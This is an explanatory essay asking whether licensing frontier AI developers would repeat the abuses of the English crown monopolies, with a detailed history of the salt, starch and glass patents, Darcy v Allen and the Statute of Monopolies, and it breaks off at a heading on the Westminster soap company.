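# Would licensing frontier AI developers repeat the abuses that led to the Statute of Monopolies?

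## What do a crown monopoly and an AI license have in common?

A crown monopoly grant was a royal document, in the form known as letters patent, that gave a named person or group in England the sole right to make, sell, import or supervise something. Edward Darcy, a courtier of Elizabeth I, held one for playing cards until a court found it invalid. The holder of such a grant was a patentee, whether or not he had invented anything. Monarchs issued the grants under the royal prerogative, meaning the powers they used without an act of Parliament, and complaints about them helped bring about the Statute of Monopolies of 1624. (The official edition has the title *Statute of Monopolies 1623*, because the session opened in February 1624, which the English calendar still counted as 1623.)

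An AI license would be an official approval that a company needs before it may release an AI model or, in some proposals, train one. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) quotes a definition under which a licensed activity is "unlawful until" the applicant proves otherwise. The United States has no statute requiring AI developers to get such a license, though by 2026 its government was in practice deciding when some models could be released.

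In both cases the law closes an activity to everyone except those the state has named or approved, who may then face fewer rivals. Supporters of both also point to a public purpose. For AI it is usually safety. For playing cards, *Generally Inconvenient* (Dent, 2009) reports that the argument in court stressed regulation, presenting the monopoly as partly a way to limit card playing by workers. So neither a respectable purpose nor the word "license" distinguishes the two. Section 4 of the Act, reproduced in *English Statute 1623*, gave a right to sue to people harmed by a monopoly or by "any such commission, grant, license, power, liberty, faculty, letters patents". The word "such" confined the remedy to documents that worked toward monopoly or the other practices the Act condemned, whatever they were called.

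### Sole rights, capped licenses, open criteria and registration

People who argue about AI licensing often run together four arrangements that treat a newcomer very differently.

Of the four, only a sole right is a monopoly by definition, because the law excludes everyone but its one holder. Not every crown grant was a sole right. Dent sorts the grants into patents for invention, permissions to do what a statute forbade, and regulatory grants, such as Sir Edward Dyer's control over tanning. The state had few paid inspectors, so some patentees supervised other people's trades or collected fines from those who broke a statute. Such grants look more like a private licensing office than like Darcy's monopoly on playing cards.

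A capped licensing scheme allows several holders but fixes their number, like a city's taxi medallions. A newcomer has to wait for a place or buy out a current holder.

An open-criteria license, such as a driver's license, must go to every applicant who meets published conditions. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, used that example to explain AI licensing: "We have to prove that we can drive before we get a license." An article in the magazine Reason quotes Smith but disputes his view, suggesting that companies asking for such a regime may like the idea of a "cozy cartel". Either description could turn out to be right, depending largely on who sets the conditions and how much it costs to be tested against them.

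Under a discretionary license, unlike one with open criteria, officials may refuse applicants by their own judgment. If they turn away every applicant after the fifth, they have set an unwritten cap of five. AI may push regulators toward discretion. Carpenter (2024), a political scientist's study of whether drug-style approval would suit frontier AI, describes approval regulation as a license that depends partly or wholly on experiments the applicant has to run. It lists the difficulty of defining the regulated product among the reasons this approach fits AI poorly. When officials cannot say exactly what they are approving, it is hard for them to publish conditions that an applicant can know it has met.

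Registration is the lightest of the four. The developer tells the government what it has built and then goes ahead. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treats registration and reporting as a way to help regulators see what the industry is doing, and discusses licenses separately, as one way to enforce safety standards. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield describes a registry in more detail. A developer would confidentially disclose a model's size, its training data, the tests run on it and its known risks, but would not have to pass any test or meet any standard. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration. Hadfield presents this "off-switch" as an advantage, for use when serious risks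 come to light. But if officials may suspend registrations at will, a registered developer is in much the same position as the holder of a discretionary license.

### What a sole right is worth

In economics, rent is income above what competition would allow. Here the word refers only to rent that comes from a legal barrier. A small hypothetical market shows how large this rent can be and who pays it.

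Suppose that buyers' demand follows P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q the number of units sold, and that each unit costs 20 to make. If anyone may sell, competition pushes the price down to 20, and buyers take 80 units. If only one seller has the right to sell, its profit is (P − 20) × Q, or (80 − Q) × Q, which is largest when Q is 40 and the price is 60. The seller then earns 40 on each of 40 units, a rent of 1,600. Buyers' surplus, the gap between what the goods were worth to them and what they paid, falls from 3,200 to 800. Of the 2,400 they lose, 1,600 goes to the seller. The other 800 goes to nobody, because it is the value above cost of the 40 units that are no longer made.

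The table below shows the effect of a cap in the same market. Its middle rows assume that each license holder chooses its own output and takes the others' output as given, which is the standard textbook model of a market with few sellers.

| Sellers | Price | Units sold | Total rent | Surplus destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Five license holders | 33 | 67 | 889 | 89 |
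| Two license holders | 47 | 53 | 1,422 | 356 |
| One holder | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |

Five independent holders do fairly little damage. Five who agree to act as one can bring the price back to 60.

An open-criteria license can also produce a monopoly, even if officials refuse no one. Suppose any firm that meets the conditions gets a license, but meeting them costs each firm 800, however much it sells. Before paying that cost, a firm alone in the market earns 1,600. If a second firm enters, each earns only 711, and both lose money. So only one firm stays, and it charges 60.

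The example leaves out the main argument for licensing, which is harm to third parties. Suppose each unit did damage worth 40 to people who neither make nor buy it. Its true cost would be 60, and the best output for society would be 40 units, which is what the monopolist sells. Restricting a trade can therefore be good policy. But the 1,600 would still go to the patentee, who has done nothing to reduce the harm, whereas a tax could have raised the same sum for the public.

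That comparison with a tax also explains why a ruler would sell such a right. A tax of 40 per unit on competing sellers would lead to the same price and sales, and raise the same 1,600. English monarchs were supposed to get Parliament's consent for taxes. An article from the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) describes the grants as a way around Parliament, in which the crown took a fee for the privilege and the public paid through higher prices. In our invented market, a courtier would pay up to 1,600 a year for the right. A monarch short of cash could also give the right away as a reward for service, which the buyers of the goods would fund.

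If a barrier to competitors is worth 1,600 a year to a firm, the firm has an incentive to spend money to get it, even though nobody proposes to auction AI licenses to favorites. In a modern state, the firm is more likely to spend that money on lobbying than on a fee to the crown.

### When an industry steers its regulator

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry intentionally steers the making or application of its regulation toward its own interests and away from the public interest. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) includes intent and action by the industry in its definition, though people often leave them out. A rule that happens to suit large firms is therefore not enough to show capture. Showing it requires a statement of the public interest that could be proved wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest, and evidence that the industry's deliberate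 action plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

This standard is demanding, and one of Carpenter and Moss's examples shows why they want it. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to adopt "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only what one interested observer predicted, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that the railroads captured the agency. They consider airline licensing by the now-abolished Civil Aeronautics Board the American case closest to full proof of capture, but even there they find the evidence of the industry's role incomplete.

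They also distinguish strong capture from weak. Capture is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a wholly new policy and agency. It is weak when the industry's influence has reduced the benefits of regulation but some remain. An AI license could create rents for the companies that hold it and still be worth having if it prevented enough harm.

Claims of capture are already common in AI policy, but most would not pass this test as they stand. The essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* treats lobbying for a license as itself a form of capture. On the stricter definition, lobbying is evidence of intent, but capture also requires a resulting shift in policy. For *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news articles for signs of corporate influence on AI law. They found 27 established patterns,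 according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. These patterns are methods of influence, and it is harder to establish whether any of them made a particular rule worse. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is more moderate. It calls industry participation an important part of policymaking, but warns that it can also lead to policy that puts private welfare ahead of public welfare.

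### Who would need the license

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. As of late 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and xAI also compete in the United States, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish models that anyone can download and that trail the leaders by some months. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that five to ten American firms were building frontier systems, and that a system cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Licensing did not cause the number of firms to be this small, so anyone who later blames a license for a lack of competitors will have to show that it kept out firms that could otherwise have paid for the computers.

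Lawmakers need a more precise definition than "near the highest capability". Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models as highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety, but they admit that this is too imprecise for a statute. Legislators have used computing power instead. Under California's law, as the National Law Review explains, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The law places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues introduced in July, also starts from computing power and then sorts developers by size. It defines "very large" developers as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development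 spending over three years.

Computing power is easy to measure, but it may already be a poor guide to a model's capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A reader on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, considered this bad news for any scheme that relies on monitoring large computers. Another reader replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still exceed that threshold. One such model is enough to make its developer a frontier developer under either text, so the definition would probably still cover the leading companies. It might not cover a newcomer that trained a comparable model with less computing power, and that newcomer would avoid both the burden and the oversight.

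### The question in a form that evidence can answer

Few authors seem to have compared AI licensing with the crown monopolies. Hadfield comes closest, recalling in a discussion of the history of registration that rulers gave guilds and chartered companies exclusive rights to a trade. Keeping a register of members, Hadfield adds, helped control entry and divide the gains between the members and the ruler. Tercek retells the struggle between crown and Parliament in *The rise and fall of royal monopolies*, part of a series about AI, but its subject is copyright.

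An AI license resembles a crown monopoly in some ways and differs from it in others. Whether licensing would repeat the old abuses depends on which features made the crown grants abusive and whether an AI license would share them. Those features may include the single holder, the ruler's freedom to choose that holder without Parliament, the money that changed hands, the patentees' power to police their own rivals, and the extension of grants to existing trades. We can look for each in the historical record and then in the text and practice of a licensing scheme. The record is disputed, however. Dent argues that many complaints against the patentees had as much to do with hard times and parliamentary politics as with anything the patentees did, so we need to check the alleged abuses before asking whether they might return.

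## How did crown monopolies work, and what harm did they do?

English monarchs gave privileges to skilled foreigners long before anyone complained of monopolies. In 1331 Edward III took a Flemish weaver, John Kempe, under his protection so that Kempe could work in England and teach his trade. He promised the same protection to other weavers, dyers and fullers who came. Such grants did not exclude anyone from a trade, and Price (1906), in *The English Patents of Monopoly*, finds that they tended to break down existing privileges.

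The crown began making exclusive grants under Elizabeth I. In 1559 Giacopo Acontio, an Italian engineer, asked her for one, arguing as an inventor would today that he had spent money on experiments and that others would copy his furnaces and "wheel-machines" without paying him. Hulme, in *The History of the Patent System under the Prerogative*, thinks this request led the crown to adopt the policy in 1561, though Acontio did not receive his own patent until 1565.

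Price counts eighteen patents for products, processes and machines in the first ten years, besides mining privileges, and twelve in the next ten. Most covered things new to England. In the 1580s the crown began granting patents for salt, starch, whale oil and paper to men who did not claim to have introduced them. The numbers for James I's reign are rougher. The letter writer John Chamberlain reported in 1620 that the eight or nine monopolies of the king's first years had multiplied "by so many scores", which taken literally means at least 160. After the Parliament of 1621 the crown gave up twenty-one grants and opened seventeen more to challenge in the courts. That total of thirty-eight is more reliable, but it excludes every grant the crown chose to protect.

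### From petition to enforcement

A grant usually began with a petition from somebody who stood to profit, who argued that it would benefit the public. Around 1611, for example, Sir George Bruce asked for a twenty-one-year salt patent. He offered to sell at twopence a bushel below the London price and to pay whatever rent the king chose.

At first Elizabeth and her chief minister, Lord Burghley, decided such requests themselves. As the requests multiplied, she had the crown's law officers check whether they were legal, and many went no further. James set up a standing body, the Commissioners for Suits, to examine petitions. Judges, ministers and the Lord Mayor of London also served as referees. City of London letters on British History Online show that the Lord Mayor called in the city's salt dealers to hear about Bruce's request and then sent their written response to the commissioners.

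If the referees approved, the crown's lawyers drafted the letters patent and the keeper of the great seal sealed them. The keeper could be a real check on grants. Lord Ellesmere, who held the seal from 1596, opposed suspicious projects for twenty years, and according to Price he lost his office for refusing patents that the king's favorites wanted. His successor, Francis Bacon, was more obliging, and the grants became worse and more numerous.

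The patent set a term of years and often a yearly payment to the crown. People at the time called this payment a rent, meaning the kind paid to a landlord, not economic rent. After about 1600 most patents also allowed the crown to revoke them if they proved "inconvenient to the commonwealth". Price argues that this apparent safeguard made ministers careless about granting patents, because they could easily revoke them. In 1617 the Privy Council, the monarch's inner circle of ministers, promised two steel patentees that it would hear no rival petitions, but by 1620 it was supporting one.

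The holder then had to enforce the grant. Many patents let the holder's deputies search premises and seize goods. Men with licenses to collect saltpeter, an ingredient of gunpowder, used their authority to dig in houses, cellars and barns. A patentee who met resistance usually went to the Privy Council, because the ordinary courts were less friendly. The Council could order suspected offenders to stay in attendance until it formally dismissed them, which was itself a punishment for anyone with a business to run. Under Charles I, the Star Chamber, a court of councillors and judges, also jailed soap makers who defied a monopoly.

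Few disputes reached an ordinary judge. In the lawsuit over Darcy's patent on playing cards, the lawyer attacking the patent could cite only three patent cases from Elizabeth's reign, and the Privy Council had heard one of those. But the Council had few officers of its own. It relied on local magistrates, who cared more about their neighbors' goodwill than about enforcing patents, so people could evade even harsh grants.

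### What the crown granted

The early patents for new industries often had strict terms. Hulme lists one from 1561 for hard white soap, which England then imported from Spain. Its two holders had to employ at least two English-born servants and make soap as good as Seville's. Town officials could inspect the soap, and the holders lost the privilege if it was proved to be bad.

The crown's export licenses, by contrast, permitted trade that was otherwise banned. Parliament had prohibited the export of many materials, such as calf-skins and unfinished cloth, to keep them for English craftsmen, but the craftsmen could not use them all. Members of Parliament denounced these exclusive licenses as monopolies, but Price judges that on the whole they did more good than harm. When James called in the cloth licenses and tried to enforce the ban, he threw the trade into disorder.

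A dispensation gave its holder the power to excuse people from a law for a fee. For example, Sir Edward Dyer had the right to pardon tanners who broke the tanning statute. One contemporary said that tanners could obey only six of its fifteen clauses, so Dyer could charge almost every tanner in England, and he and his deputies became notorious for extortion. Price points out that such a patentee would earn most by setting the fee low enough for large numbers to pay. The ban then became a private tax on the trade, and the conduct that Parliament had forbidden continued.

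James gave a supervisory patent to a Scottish favorite, the Duke of Lennox, whose deputies inspected and sealed some eighty new kinds of cloth. Clothmakers accused the deputies of seizing cloth without authority and of making owners who didn't pay a bribe wait for inspection until they had missed their market. Later complaints said that the deputies rented out the stamps and let drapers seal their own cloth, which would mean the trade was paying for quality control it no longer received.

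The crown also handed existing trades to one person. These grants caused the most anger, and salt, starch and glass show how they worked.

### Salt and starch

In 1585 the crown gave Thomas Wilkes, a clerk of the Privy Council, a patent to supply white salt to the east-coast ports of Lynn and Boston, and it soon added Hull. The Council recorded the grant as "a principal part of his maintenance", so in effect salt buyers were paying a government salary. The renewed patent allowed others to bring in salt if Wilkes supplied too little, but the eastern ports still complained. In the Parliament of 1601, critics claimed that Wilkes and his deputy had raised the price of a bushel from 14 pence to 14 shillings, a twelvefold increase.

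The claim came from opponents during a political fight. Dent also reports a suggestion that the patent covered only white salt, the product of a new industry, and not common salt. Elizabeth still canceled it without waiting for a trial.

A later salt monopoly offers better evidence on prices. In 1636 Charles I gave a company the sole right to supply the coast from Southampton to Newcastle. Salt there had cost about £3 to £3 10s. a wey, a measure of 40 bushels in London. Under the company it cost between £4 15s. and £6, while west of Southampton, where the company had no monopoly, the price did not rise. These figures come from a fish merchant who opposed the company, but Cambridge prices show a similar pattern:

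| Years | Price of a quarter of salt at Cambridge |
|---|---|
| 1630–35 (usual price) | 13s. 4d. |
| 1636–38 | 18s. 8d. to 19s. |
| 1640 | 27s. 4d., later 16s. |
| 1641, after Parliament recalled the patent | 13s. to 16s. 2d. |

A price increase of about 40 percent, and briefly of 100 percent, is serious for a necessity. These figures also make it hard to believe that the twelvefold increase claimed in 1601 was typical.

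The starch monopoly was officially meant to save food. Starch makers used wheat, so the patent of the late 1580s required its holder, Richard Young, to use only bran. Its financial purpose was to collect debts that Young and the next holder, Sir John Pakington, owed the queen. When their creditors agreed that Young should receive £500 a year from the monopoly, Elizabeth took the income herself, toward the £9,000 he owed her. Price thinks only the queen's financial interest explains why the Council pursued illegal starch makers so hard.

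London's grocers, who had run the starch trade, had to accept the patentees' terms to stay in it. The patentees' deputies took bribes to be lenient with offenders. Only four works in and around London were licensed, because a few large sites were easier to control than many small ones. Yet according to evidence Price cites, even the licensed works used good wheat flour, and people who knew the business thought it a delusion that starch could be made from bran alone. After the monopoly ended, many small makers started up, but total production did not increase. This suggests that the patent had changed who made starch but saved little wheat.

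### Mansell's glass

Glass furnaces burned wood, and many people feared for the forests. In 1611 James gave Sir Edward Zouch and three partners the exclusive right to make glass with coal. French families who had settled in England around 1570, among them the Henzeys, Tyzacks and Bungars, had built up much of the industry without any exclusive privilege. The idea of using coal did not come from Zouch and his partners, and independent makers later said that they had already been using it successfully before anyone had a patent.

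Sir Robert Mansell, a naval administrator and courtier, joined the partnership in 1615 and eventually bought out the others. Anyone could still make glass with wood, and openly granting the partners the whole industry would have defied the courts' ruling on playing cards. James got around this in May 1615 by banning wood in glassmaking, to protect the forests, and banning imports. Since only the patentees could use coal, they now had the entire trade. The wood ban applied to everyone and had a respectable purpose, but together with the coal patent it created a monopoly that neither measure would have created alone.

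The patentees kept any glass forfeited under the ban. The Privy Council ordered the arrest of several Henzeys and Tyzacks, and of workers it suspected of planning to leave the country. It also told the Court of Exchequer to punish offenders summarily. Buyers soon complained that glass was poor, undersized, scarce and expensive. Witnesses certified that Mansell's own works were burning wood.

Mansell told Parliament in 1624 that he was saving fuel, employing 4,000 people and selling cheap glass. His rivals denied all of it. They said he had raised prices although his costs had not gone up. They also argued that the forests had never needed this protection, because glassmaking earned too little to pay for expensive wood, and the price of fuel would have driven the glassmakers away or made them switch to coal long before a forest was in danger.

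The rivals had also offered to pay the king £1,000 a year, the same sum he charged the patentees, if he let everyone make glass. They said they would sell it at two shillings per pound less than Mansell. If they could have kept that promise, the crown could have raised the same money without a monopoly, but it kept the monopoly. When Isaac Bungar tried to test the patent in court in 1626, the Council first allowed the suit and then stopped it, calling such trials a danger to the royal prerogative.

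Mansell may not have got rich. He said in 1635 that he had sunk £30,000 into the business. Price points out that much of Mansell's capital had gone to buy out partners and earlier patents that would have been worthless in an open market. Earlier holders had already taken the profit, so buyers could pay monopoly prices while the current holder struggled.

### Inns, alehouses and gold thread

Three of the most hated grants of James's reign covered licensing inns, licensing alehouses, and making gold and silver thread. Price traces all three to a group around the king's favorite, the Duke of Buckingham, and his brothers Edward and Christopher Villiers. Sir Giles Mompesson and Sir Francis Michell were their most active agents.

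It was reasonable for a government to license places that sold drink, and Dent counts the oversight of alehouses among the grants with a real public benefit. Parliament seems to have agreed, since the Statute of 1624 spared tavern licenses as long as the money went to the king and not to any private person. The dispute was therefore more about who issued the licenses and kept the fees than about whether taverns should need them.

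The referees had approved all three grants. The House of Commons investigated them in 1621, and James revoked them, but Mompesson had already fled abroad. The schemes had brought the Treasury little or nothing.

### Where the money went

Elizabeth's patentees mostly owed token payments and often failed to make even those. Price doubts that the money covered the cost of protecting the patentees. James sought revenue more openly, especially after Parliament refused him taxes in 1614, but he did no better. The crown spent the £1,000 glass payment on pensions to earlier patentees. The cloth-sealing patent brought in £100 a year from a tax that the crown would have levied anyway. Excluding such items, Price estimates that true monopoly payments came to barely £50 a year around 1619. Taxes voted by Parliament had averaged £100,000. James himself took over the business in alum, a chemical that dyers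 needed, and lost many thousands of pounds.

Elizabeth and James collected almost none of the monopoly profits in cash. Instead, granting monopolies let them pay clerks less than a full salary, enable debtors to repay the queen, and reward favorites. The patentees and their deputies kept part of what the public paid. Some of the rest went to buying out earlier holders, and some was lost through bad management.

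### How far the grants can be defended

Dent offers the fullest defense of the monopolies. Many grants required their holders to train apprentices or employ English workers, at a time when many people were looking for work because landowners had enclosed fields. Patents also protected new industries from established foreign ones. Critics who complained about the price of drinking glasses in 1601 were comparing an English product with a cheaper import, a complaint that can be made against any infant industry. Dent also argues that the complaints were partly political, since members of Parliament often spoke for ports and merchants with their own interests at stake, and the crown was burdening its subjects in other ways too.

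This argument works well for the early grants, and Price, a much harsher judge, accepts that the first glass patents of 1567 and 1574 were legitimate. It is less convincing for the later ones. When Elizabeth promised the drinking-glass monopoly to the courtier Sir Jerome Bowes in 1592, the stated reasons were his personal services and a yearly payment. Price finds that no glass patent from then on rewarded an invention. An infant-industry argument also requires the protected industry to mature, but the glassmakers told Parliament in 1624 that fifty years of monopolies had taught the craft to very few English people, if any.

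### What made a grant abusive

The harm from crown monopolies came from a combination of features, and the table sets out six. Its last column gives counterexamples from Hulme and Price, which show that Tudor officials knew how to do without each of them. Exclusivity alone was not enough to make a grant harmful. The patents for mechanical inventions were exclusive, and officials chose who got them, yet they caused little trouble because they took nothing from people already at work. Nor was a bad purpose the usual problem, since saving wheat and protecting forests were sensible aims.

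| Feature | Where it did harm | Where the crown did without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive control of a trade that others already practice | Glass after 1615 | A 1562 patent for draining mines left older machines free to use |
| Officials choose a named person, and can drop that person at will | Salt, given to a Council clerk; steel, where the Council changed sides | Ordinary grain exports had automatic licenses that depended on local prices |
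| Payment or favor to whoever makes the grant | Starch, which repaid debts to the queen | A 1562 patent for a dredging machine rewarded the holder's own work |
| The holder, or the holder's deputies, police the trade | Cloth seals, starch | Wardens of the leather sellers' company inspected Spanish-style leather |
| Ordinary courts cannot review the grant | Glass in 1626 | The Court of Exchequer heard a dispute over a patented sieve for lead ore, and the patent failed because miners already used such sieves |
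| The terms do not serve the public purpose | Starch made from wheat flour; wood burned in Mansell's glassworks | A 1563 patent for fuel-saving ovens lapsed if the holders overcharged |

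## Why did Parliament pass the Statute of Monopolies, and did it work?

Members of Parliament objected to crown monopolies long before they could do much about them. When one complained in 1571, the Privy Council summoned and reprimanded him. Elizabeth responded more gently in 1597, after the House of Commons sent a bill against monopolies to a committee. She asked her subjects, through the keeper of the great seal, not to take away her prerogative, "the chiefest flower of her garden", and promised that every patent would be tested at law.

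Elizabeth did not keep the promise. Price reports that in the Parliament of 1601, her critics produced a list of patents she had granted since making it. The Commons first voted her a generous tax. Laurence Hide then introduced a bill that he described as an explanation of the common law, the law judges had developed through their decisions, which meant that by his account it took away nothing the queen lawfully had.

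Much of the debate was about whether to petition Elizabeth, which would leave the remedy to her, or to pass a bill, which would bind her if she agreed to it. Members who remembered 1597 saw no point in another petition. Francis Bacon, who defended the patents, called the bill's exception for corporations inconsistent. Sir Walter Raleigh, who held several monopolies, offered to give them up if the House wished. The queen's secretary, Robert Cecil, could not get a hearing for any patent, and complained that the proceedings were "more fit for a grammar-school than a parliament".

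Elizabeth then told the House that she would reform the abuses herself. On November 28 she revoked the worst patents by proclamation and allowed anyone to challenge the others in court. The Commons dropped the bill. According to a letter written two weeks later, she acted by proclamation rather than statute so that her mercy would seem "the more superabundant". Her choice also meant that her successor could resume the old practice without breaking any act of Parliament.

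It is hard to know how far the public shared the Commons' anger. Dent found only one specific report of public anger, from Cecil, who said he had heard someone in the street call out, "God prosper those that further the overthrow of these monopolies." Dent also connects the vigor of the debate with the death in 1598 of Lord Burghley, Elizabeth's chief minister, and with the competition for influence as the queen grew old. These circumstances may explain why members attacked monopolies when they did, but they do not show that the complaints were false.

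### The playing-card case

Within months a London haberdasher took advantage of the proclamation and infringed Edward Darcy's patent, which covered importing, making and selling playing cards. Darcy sued him in the case now known as *Darcy v Allen*. The judges of the Queen's Bench heard argument three times and decided in the spring of 1603, just after Elizabeth's death.

Two of the crown's law officers, Edward Coke and Thomas Fleming, argued for Darcy. They said cards were a "vanity" and not ordinary merchandise. They argued that the queen could ban cards altogether or tolerate them in part, because servants cheated their masters and wasted working time over them. The haberdasher's lawyer, Nicholas Fuller, replied that the patent supplied card players rather than restraining them, since Darcy had boasted in his own pleadings of importing 4,000 gross of cards "for the necessary use of the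 subject". Fuller also argued that if the queen could not take twelve pence from a subject without Parliament, even for a war, she could not take away a moderate recreation either.

Fuller allowed one exception. If a man brought a new trade or a useful machine into the country through his own expense or invention, the monarch could give him a monopoly for a reasonable time, until others had learned it.

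The court found Darcy's patent void. Coke's report of the case lists three harms that always accompany a monopoly: the price rises, the quality falls, and people who used to work in the trade become poor. It adds that the queen had been "deceived" in making the grant, a polite formula that let judges cancel a monarch's act without blaming the monarch.

Later lawyers have relied heavily on Coke's report, but he had argued the losing side and published it only in 1615. Price takes the lawyers' arguments mainly from two other reporters, Moore and Noy, but the court's reasons from Coke alone, so we cannot be sure that the judges themselves named the three harms. Fuller's rule about inventions, which Price calls a legal classic, was one lawyer's concession in a case that did not involve an invention.

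The decision also concerned only one man's control of a trade that others already practiced, not a general right to trade. Dent points out that courts accepted restrictions imposed by the City of London, and that nobody successfully challenged the great trading corporations. Nachbar, in *Monopoly, Mercantilism, and Intellectual Property*, concludes that the case and the later Statute both support relying on politics and coalitions, rather than lawsuits, to check exclusive rights. Nachbar traces *Darcy* to a political settlement, which is plausible because the suit depended on the queen's promise not to interfere.

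### James's promises and the inquiries of 1621

James I suspended the existing monopolies in 1603 until his Council could examine them, and for a while the Commons trusted him. By 1606 its Committee of Grievances was considering patents again. In July 1610 the House complained that abuses were growing and that the crown still had not kept its promise to let the courts judge certain patents.

James responded with a declaration known as the Book of Bounty. He said that monopolies and grants of power to excuse people from penal statutes were against the law, and he forbade anyone to ask him for them. He made an exception for new inventions, as long as they did not raise prices at home, hurt trade or otherwise prove "inconvenient". But he kept making the grants he had condemned.

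In 1621 the House of Commons investigated the patents for inns, alehouses and gold thread. It could not reach Mompesson, who had fled. It ordered a punishment for his associate Michell, but found that it had no power to impose one and had to leave his case to the House of Lords, which stripped him of his knighthood and barred him from public office.

The Commons also investigated the referees who had approved the grants. They dropped this inquiry once James and the Duke of Buckingham had disowned the patentees, but Parliament still impeached Bacon, by then lord chancellor, reviving a form of trial it had not used since the fifteenth century. The formal charge was taking bribes from people with cases before him, but Price believes that anger about the patents was a large part of the motive. Parliament could not punish the king for a bad grant, but officials who approved one now risked impeachment.

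Dent doubts that monopolies explain all of this. Mompesson was also notorious for searching out land that the crown could claim from its occupiers, and it is unclear how much each activity contributed to his fall. "Monopoly" had also become a general term of abuse. Members used it even against a bill to protect fish by banning fine nets and another to have Trinity House, a maritime corporation, supervise lighthouses.

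The Lords rejected a bill against monopolies in December 1621, apparently because its wording was unflattering to King James. A new version passed both houses in May 1624. By then James's son Charles was gaining power, and he wanted money for a war with Spain. Dent argues that Charles was ready to give way on domestic matters to get it. Trade had been depressed since the start of the decade, which strengthened the Commons' position. The preamble also made it easier for James to agree by presenting the law as a way to enforce his own Book of Bounty.

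### What the Statute did

Section 1 voided all past and future grants "for the sole buying, selling, making, working, or using of anything" within England and Wales. It also voided grants that let a patentee excuse people from a statute or settle with offenders for a fee. Section 2 required the common-law courts to decide whether any such grant was valid, in order to end the Privy Council's practice of judging patents itself.

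Section 4 gave people a reason to sue by letting anyone whose goods a monopolist seized, or whose business he disturbed, recover three times the damage and double the legal costs (*English Statute of Monopolies of 1623*). Anyone who used an order from outside the courts to delay such a suit faced the penalties of praemunire, an old offense punishable by imprisonment and loss of property. Since the Council had regularly protected patentees by stopping lawsuits, this provision was potentially the most important in the act.

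Under Section 6, the Statute's famous exception, the crown could still grant a monopoly for up to fourteen years to the "true and first inventor" of a new manufacture that nobody else in the country was using. The grant also had to be lawful and, much as in the Book of Bounty, could not raise domestic prices, damage trade or be "generally inconvenient". Dent explains that an "inventor" could be someone who brought a known technique from abroad, so the test was whether an industry was new to England. Coke thought an invention inconvenient if it put many laborers out of work, a rule that would have excluded many of the most useful machines.

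Parliament did not define a monopoly. When the Lord Chief Justice complained, Coke replied that definitions in law were most dangerous. The loose term allowed members with different grievances to vote for the same bill. Parliament then added exemptions for arrangements that powerful people wanted to keep.

| What Parliament exempted | What this left in place |
|---|---|
| Existing grants made or confirmed by act of Parliament | Monopolies that Parliament itself had approved |
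| Existing patents for new inventions, for up to 21 years | Grants already made to inventors |
| London, other towns, craft companies and companies of merchants | Local trade restrictions and the great overseas monopolies |
| Printing, saltpeter, gunpowder and cannon | Crown control of the press and of munitions |
| Public offices and tavern licenses | Posts and permissions that the crown granted by patent |
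| Alum, smalt (a blue pigment), Mansell's glass and the hostmen who controlled Newcastle's coal trade | Specific people's existing privileges |

Primary Sources on Copyright, an online archive, confirms that the Statute left the printing and munitions privileges untouched. Parliament protected them only after a dispute, which is recorded in notes in British History Online's *19th April 1624*. One side claimed that all kings had a prerogative to license the printing of books. The other answered that the king could not give the sale of Saint Augustine's works to one man and Saint Ambrose's to another. A proposal to protect the sole right to write certain court documents drew the reply, "Either monopolies or no monopolies."

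The Lords obtained the exemption for Sir Robert Mansell's glass patent and passed the bill only after Prince Charles intervened. The Commons had declared the patent a grievance in 1621 but accepted the exemption to save the bill.

Even so, the Commons meant the exemptions to leave a grant's legality unchanged. An exempted grant was to have the force it would have had if the act had never passed, "and of none other", so a court could still find it void. But the Privy Council treated the exemption clause as approval and used it to stop lawsuits against the patentees named in it.

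The official *Statute of Monopolies 1623* shows that section 6, the exception for inventions, is still in force in the United Kingdom, but that Parliament repealed the sections on common-law trial and treble damages in 1969. Australian patent law also still uses section 6 in one of its tests for what an inventor can patent.

### How Charles I used the corporations

Charles I governed without Parliament from 1629 to 1640, so he had no parliamentary taxes. The Statute stopped him from openly granting one courtier a monopoly on a trade such as salt or cards, but it exempted "corporations, companies, or fellowships of any art". If he incorporated the patentees, they could run a national monopoly in the form of a craft company.

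Bacon had seen this gap in 1601, and James had already used the method for starch. Parliament left the gap open because it wanted to protect small masters in the traditional town companies. Price thinks members failed to see that this protection was "a policy of monopoly in disguise".

The new companies mostly existed to raise money for the king. In 1638, London's silk weavers gained control over silk weavers throughout the country in exchange for a payment on every pound of silk. They also agreed to suppress a recently invented broad loom. London companies also gained control of pinmakers everywhere and of the playing-card trade, 25 years after the court had freed that trade from Darcy's monopoly. The card makers' company had the right to search throughout England, and each gross of cards required a payment of 12 shillings to the king and another 12 for a seal.

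### The Westminster soap company

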